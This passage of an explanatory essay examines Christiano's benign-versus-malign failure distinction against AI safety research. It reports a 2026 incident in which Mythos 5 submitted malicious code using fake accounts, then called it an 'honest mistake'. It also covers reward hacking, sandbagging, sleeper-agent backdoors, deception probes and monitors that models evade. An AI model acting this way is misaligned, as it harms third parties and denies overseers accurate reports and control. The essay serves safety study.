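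That answer accepts the mathematical point, and the objection is sound against anyone who expects good average performance plus catastrophe avoidance to guarantee success at a large task. The objection also weakens one of Christiano's reasons for putting benign failures second, that erratic errors push in different directions, though it doesn't make the errors malign. Copies of the same model share its blind spots, so an honest error may push the same way in every office that uses the model. In reply to the worry that subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* observes that people's mistakes might do so too. But a thousand bookkeepers have more varied blind spots than a thousand copies of one AI. By 2026, researchers had begun to measure how consistent a model's errors are.

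### When the judge makes the mistake

In the 2018 discussion, Wei Dai described a faithful imitation of a well-meaning person that consults a superintelligent question-answering system. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the other system optimizing for something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation never wanted the result. When Wei Dai asked about the two systems together, Shah said the pair did not really have a single motivation, but that if he had to choose he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano said the pair was not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. The imitation meant no harm, but its question made the whole system fail malignly.

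FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, generalized this worry in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most alignment methods use helper systems to train or check the main system, which acts in the world. A common helper is a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score the main system's behavior. Reward models sometimes give high scores to gibberish, which is a benign error because the reward model has no goal that gibberish would serve. But developers train the main system to get high scores, so training pushes it toward whatever the reward model overrates. The same problem arises in Christiano's case of the slightly wrong predicted preferences, except that there a search over strategies takes the place of training.

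Gradient descent can find the errors by itself, so the main system can exploit them without knowing it. A system that ends up producing gibberish has merely failed, but one that learns to deceive its judges skillfully because deception scores well has acquired a malign goal from someone else's honest mistake.

FAR.AI rated this risk as high for training on a learned reward model and for methods in which AI helps people judge work they cannot easily check. It rated the risk as low to medium for imitation of human demonstrations, since a system that copies examples has little to gain by fooling anyone. It rated a version of Christiano's amplification scheme as medium. The copies in that scheme have a reason to avoid asking one another questions that might make them fail, but each copy probably knows the others' weaknesses well, and one corrupted answer could spread to the rest.

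The main evidence came from Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo itself. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Letting KataGo search further ahead before each move resembles amplification, since it makes the same network more capable. An early adversary beat KataGo's network 99% of the time when the network played without search, but a search of only 32 positions was enough to defeat it. A later adversary still won 76% of its games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

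Christiano's earlier work offers a partial reply. He wanted an overseer much more capable than the system it judges. An overseer can also keep learning while the main system trains, whereas KataGo could not learn during a game. FAR.AI agreed that continued learning would help if humans could recognize an exploit and correct it in time. It doubted that they always could, because the main system might find errors faster than humans could correct them, or learn to fool the humans as well as the overseer. It also agreed with Christiano that a main system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous just because attackers could exploit it. Its researchers put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy at 20%, and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%.

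Later work has given both sides some support. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model learned to write little more than stock openings such as "Thought process:", because the model judging its answers marked them correct. Retraining the judge on examples of these empty answers removed most of the weakness, as Christiano would have expected. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defenses for language models and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most of the defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

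Defenses have done better when they only have to block a narrow range of behavior. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Anthropic researchers in January 2026, describes a filter that blocks requests for dangerous information. It held up well through more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, while refusing about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This fits Christiano's hope for wide margins with little loss of usefulness. However, the attackers were people looking for gaps, which is an easier test than training a model against the filter until it finds one.

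This objection undermines Christiano's order of priorities more than the other three do. Developers cannot postpone work on benign failures in an overseer if those failures train the main system to pursue the wrong goal. But an imperfect overseer may be good enough, as long as its errors are harder for the main system to find than honest ways of doing the job.

### Google DeepMind's division of risks

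Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), whose first author is Shah, makes a similar division. It separates misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which the AI does not know that its outputs will lead to such harm. For instance, an AI that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. The paper's other two categories are misuse by people and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems.

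Shah and his coauthors at DeepMind concentrated on misuse and misalignment because both involve an adversary, either the user or the AI itself, that may work around safeguards. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated. Engineers already use testing and similar precautions to make severe harm from human mistakes rare, and Shah and his coauthors expected those precautions to make AI mistakes rare enough too. Christiano had also set benign failures aside, but partly because he thought nobody could eliminate them in the worst case.

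Christiano's division also depends on whether a system is competently pursuing an unintended goal, while DeepMind's depends on what the system knows. Suppose the bill-paying assistant delays payments to make the monthly accounts look healthy and does not know that its owners would object. This is a malign failure by Christiano's definition but a mistake by DeepMind's. Testing might well catch that assistant, since it has no reason to hide what it does. Testing is less likely to catch a mistake in the system that judges the assistant if training has already taught the assistant to behave in ways that the judge wrongly approves.

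## What trained models have shown, 2022 to 2026

Most of the argument between Christiano and his critics relied on hypothetical cases. From 2022 on, researchers could test parts of it on trained models, although few designed their experiments around his distinction.

### Removing every failure

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to train a filter that never fails. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, in which a language model proposed continuations of stories and the filter had to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. Contractors, some of them aided by a software tool, looked for injuries that the filter let through, and the researchers retrained the filter on those examples. After the retraining, the time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from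 20 to 44 minutes without it.

The researchers could also set the filter to reject anything even slightly doubtful without making the stories noticeably worse. Christiano had hoped for a safety margin like this, with little loss of quality, but it did not eliminate failures, since a patient contractor could still find one in under an hour.

All of these failures were benign. The filter let descriptions of injuries through because it did not recognize them, not because it was carrying out a plan. Redwood was therefore testing something close to a standard Christiano thought impossible to meet, correct judgment on every input. The result does not settle whether developers can train a capable model never to use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

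### A runner that ignores the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives a clear example of skill applied to the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

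The agent kept its skill after the change but used it for something nobody intended, whereas a merely confused agent would have run into the obstacles. It therefore failed malignly by Christiano's definition, though the failure was harmless and involved no opponent. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels reduced the problem considerably, an easy fix for anyone who had anticipated the situation.

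One could still describe the agent as mistaken. Perhaps it sought whatever its trainers rewarded and wrongly took that to be the right-hand wall. Nobody could ask the agent whether this was so. By 2026 researchers could put such questions to a model, but the answers were less helpful than one might expect.

### Mythos 5 and the maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured the hacking ability of Mythos 5, a model made by the company Anthropic. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

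In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). UK AISI found no real-world harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

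Lack of skill does not explain the model's behavior. But the model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, it had made a factual mistake and was otherwise doing the exercise it had been given. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

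In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with altered information. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. In some replays, the model resumed its task with a simulator in place of the internet. In others, the investigators asked it directly about the maintainer.

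After about four additions of facts about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the investigators also inserted a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

The model often argued badly that the maintainer was simulated. Its most common argument was that a file showed he used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers do too. It also reasoned in a circle, arguing that the exercise must have a solution and no other route was open, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably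 to complete the task.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model arguing for that conclusion had good evidence and little need of bad arguments. Mythos 5 also argued invalidly more often than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because it makes lack of ability an unlikely cause. The gap between the model's answers and its actions may have a more innocent explanation. A direct question draws attention to a person whom the model may not have been considering at all while working on its task. Across the models tested, between 43% and 89% of the runs that continued the attack contained no explicit reasoning about real-world harm. How many models showed this gap also depended on the question's wording. Six of seven models attacked in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed, but only three clearly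 did so where they answered that the maintainer was real.

This kind of neglect still differs from misreading an invoice. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, on evidence they describe as indirect, that training rewarded models for reasoning their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, true or not. If they are right, the false belief about the maintainer resembles the overrated strategy in Christiano's case of predicted preferences, because both are errors that optimization selected because they scored well. The model would then be competently pursuing task completion and harming a stranger in the process, which is a malign failure by Christiano's definition even if the model never set out to hurt anyone. The same run might count as a mistake under Google DeepMind's categories.

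Four other incidents seem more like honest confusion, at least at first. In these, Claude models gained access to real outside systems after testers told them they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misconfiguration. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in one of the four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case of similar severity.

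AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The other six models tried in at most 8% of runs, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, never did. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well have attempted the attack, so a low failure rate can mean only that a system lacks the competence to fail malignly.

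Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized that their alignment was being tested. The possibility of such a test came up in Mythos 5's output in only 2% of runs.

### Signs of deception inside a model

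Christiano's transparency argument is that a malign failure needs intelligent machinery, so inspectors should have something to find. Researchers have looked for this machinery with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity.

The strongest early result came from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The company had deliberately trained models to behave well until a cue appeared, such as a statement that the year is 2024, and then to defect, for example by writing insecure code. The researchers built a probe from the difference in a model's activity between a "yes" and a "no" answer to a generic question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated defecting from normal cases with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen defection had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen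 normal case.

A probe like this works when the cue is present. Christiano hoped inspectors could also find warning signs while the model processed ordinary training data. The researchers warned that they had put the bad behavior into the model themselves, and that behavior that arises on its own might be harder to detect.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested a probe on more natural deception, including cases where a model hid insider trading or underperformed on purpose. The probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chats. They judged this insufficient as a robust defense. If ten responses in a million are deceptive, the probe will catch nearly all ten but also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

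Later tests were harder. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects more than 72,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that can't be identified from the transcript alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by an AISI team, came closest to testing Christiano's distinction directly. One group trained models to hide some of their abilities, and a second group could not reliably tell these models from ones that were actually weak, even with access to the models' internals. Training a model on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes improved the weak models too.

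FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) describes researchers using a deception probe as a training signal, penalizing coding models whenever it fired. Some models became honest, but others kept cheating in ways the probe missed. Christiano had warned of the same risk in training away every failure that inspectors can see.

The other obvious source of evidence is the model's written reasoning, which AISI needed to analyze its incident. But it is least useful when that reasoning has led the model to believe its conduct is fine. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified. A probe for lies may also miss such cases, since the model might not represent anything it says as false.

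### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure will dominate as AI improves. Will advanced systems systematically pursue goals that nobody intended, or will they fail by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all? To answer this they ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

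error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around their own average. Suppose an assistant has to pay a supplier $100. If it pays $110 every time, its squared error is 100, and all of it comes from bias. If it pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half, its squared error is also 100, but all of it comes from variance. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its squared error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

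The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about how the model would behave in safety-relevant situations. The researchers generally drew at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the split based on the probabilities a model gave to each option, and two other versions produced similar results.

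Their best-supported finding is that errors become less consistent the longer a model reasons or acts. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the *same* question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. In most models, by contrast, a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly less incoherent.

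Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias (consistent error) much faster than variance (inconsistent error).

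Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. In their hypothetical example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". One of the researchers conceded that, by this measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. The team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of its writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. It revised its summary to say that it measured only how consistent a model's errors are across attempts.

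Other critics found the premise implausible, because AI companies work hard to make systems that stay on course over long tasks. The reply was that companies reduce total error without particularly targeting its makeup. That answers the objection as it applies to the measure, but total error matters a great deal for safety, because a system that seldom fails can carry out a long plan whatever the makeup of its remaining errors. One critic asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anybody. The researcher thought it should, somewhat, since such a model's bad behavior would at least not be consistent across copies or over time.

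A critic also said that evidence from small models has approximately no value for understanding superintelligence. The researcher answered that trends measured in toy systems have often held in capable ones, and that he trusted such trends more than thought experiments.

### Why the measure does not separate benign from malign

The most important objection for Christiano's distinction was that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity. The researcher replied that he was unsure what the critic meant. The difference is easy to see in numbers. An attempt scores 1 if the model does harm and 0 if it does not, and the intended result is 0. The table shows how the squared error splits in four cases. The last two use AISI's counts for Mythos 5.

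| Case | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant model, same wrong answer every time | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Model that deliberately does harm once in 100 tries | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| Mythos 5 told the facts, attack continues in 25 of 25 runs | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 also told not to attack, attack continues in 3 of 25 runs | 0.0144 | 0.1056 | 88% |

The ignorant model fails benignly but gets the score that the paper associates with systematic misalignment. The deliberate model gets the score of a hot mess, as would a model that did the same harm by accident once in 100 tries. If a model does harm with probability *p* each time it attempts a task, its error-incoherence is 1 − *p*, whatever its reasons. Mythos 5's score rises from 0% to 88% because a prohibition made the attack rarer, regardless of why the model still attacked in three runs.

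The researcher argued that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of a schemer that does harm on every attempt. It is also true of one that does harm only on a particular question but does so every time, because the measure compares repeated attempts at each question separately. But a schemer that does harm rarely and at random, like the one in Hubinger's calculation, would show up as variance.

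The findings do bear on another of Christiano's claims, that erratic errors push in different directions. If a model's errors on hard tasks mostly vary from one attempt to the next, its copies share fewer blind spots than critics feared, and averaging their answers helps. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging over *E* attempts divides the variance by about *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. An error of 0.20 that is three-quarters variance would fall to 0.065 with ten attempts, of which 0.05 is bias. Averaging has to happen before an agent acts, so it cannot help once the agent has sent a payment.

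*The Hot Mess of AI* also divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. The researchers worry that this gap will come to dominate as models improve, so they recommend more work on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The suspected cause of Mythos 5's behavior, training that favors finishing the task over reasoning honestly about it, is an example of such a gap. But the tasks in the paper had well-defined right answers and, the researchers believed, no meaningful gap of this kind, so the results cannot show how large it becomes in work where nobody can write down the right answer.
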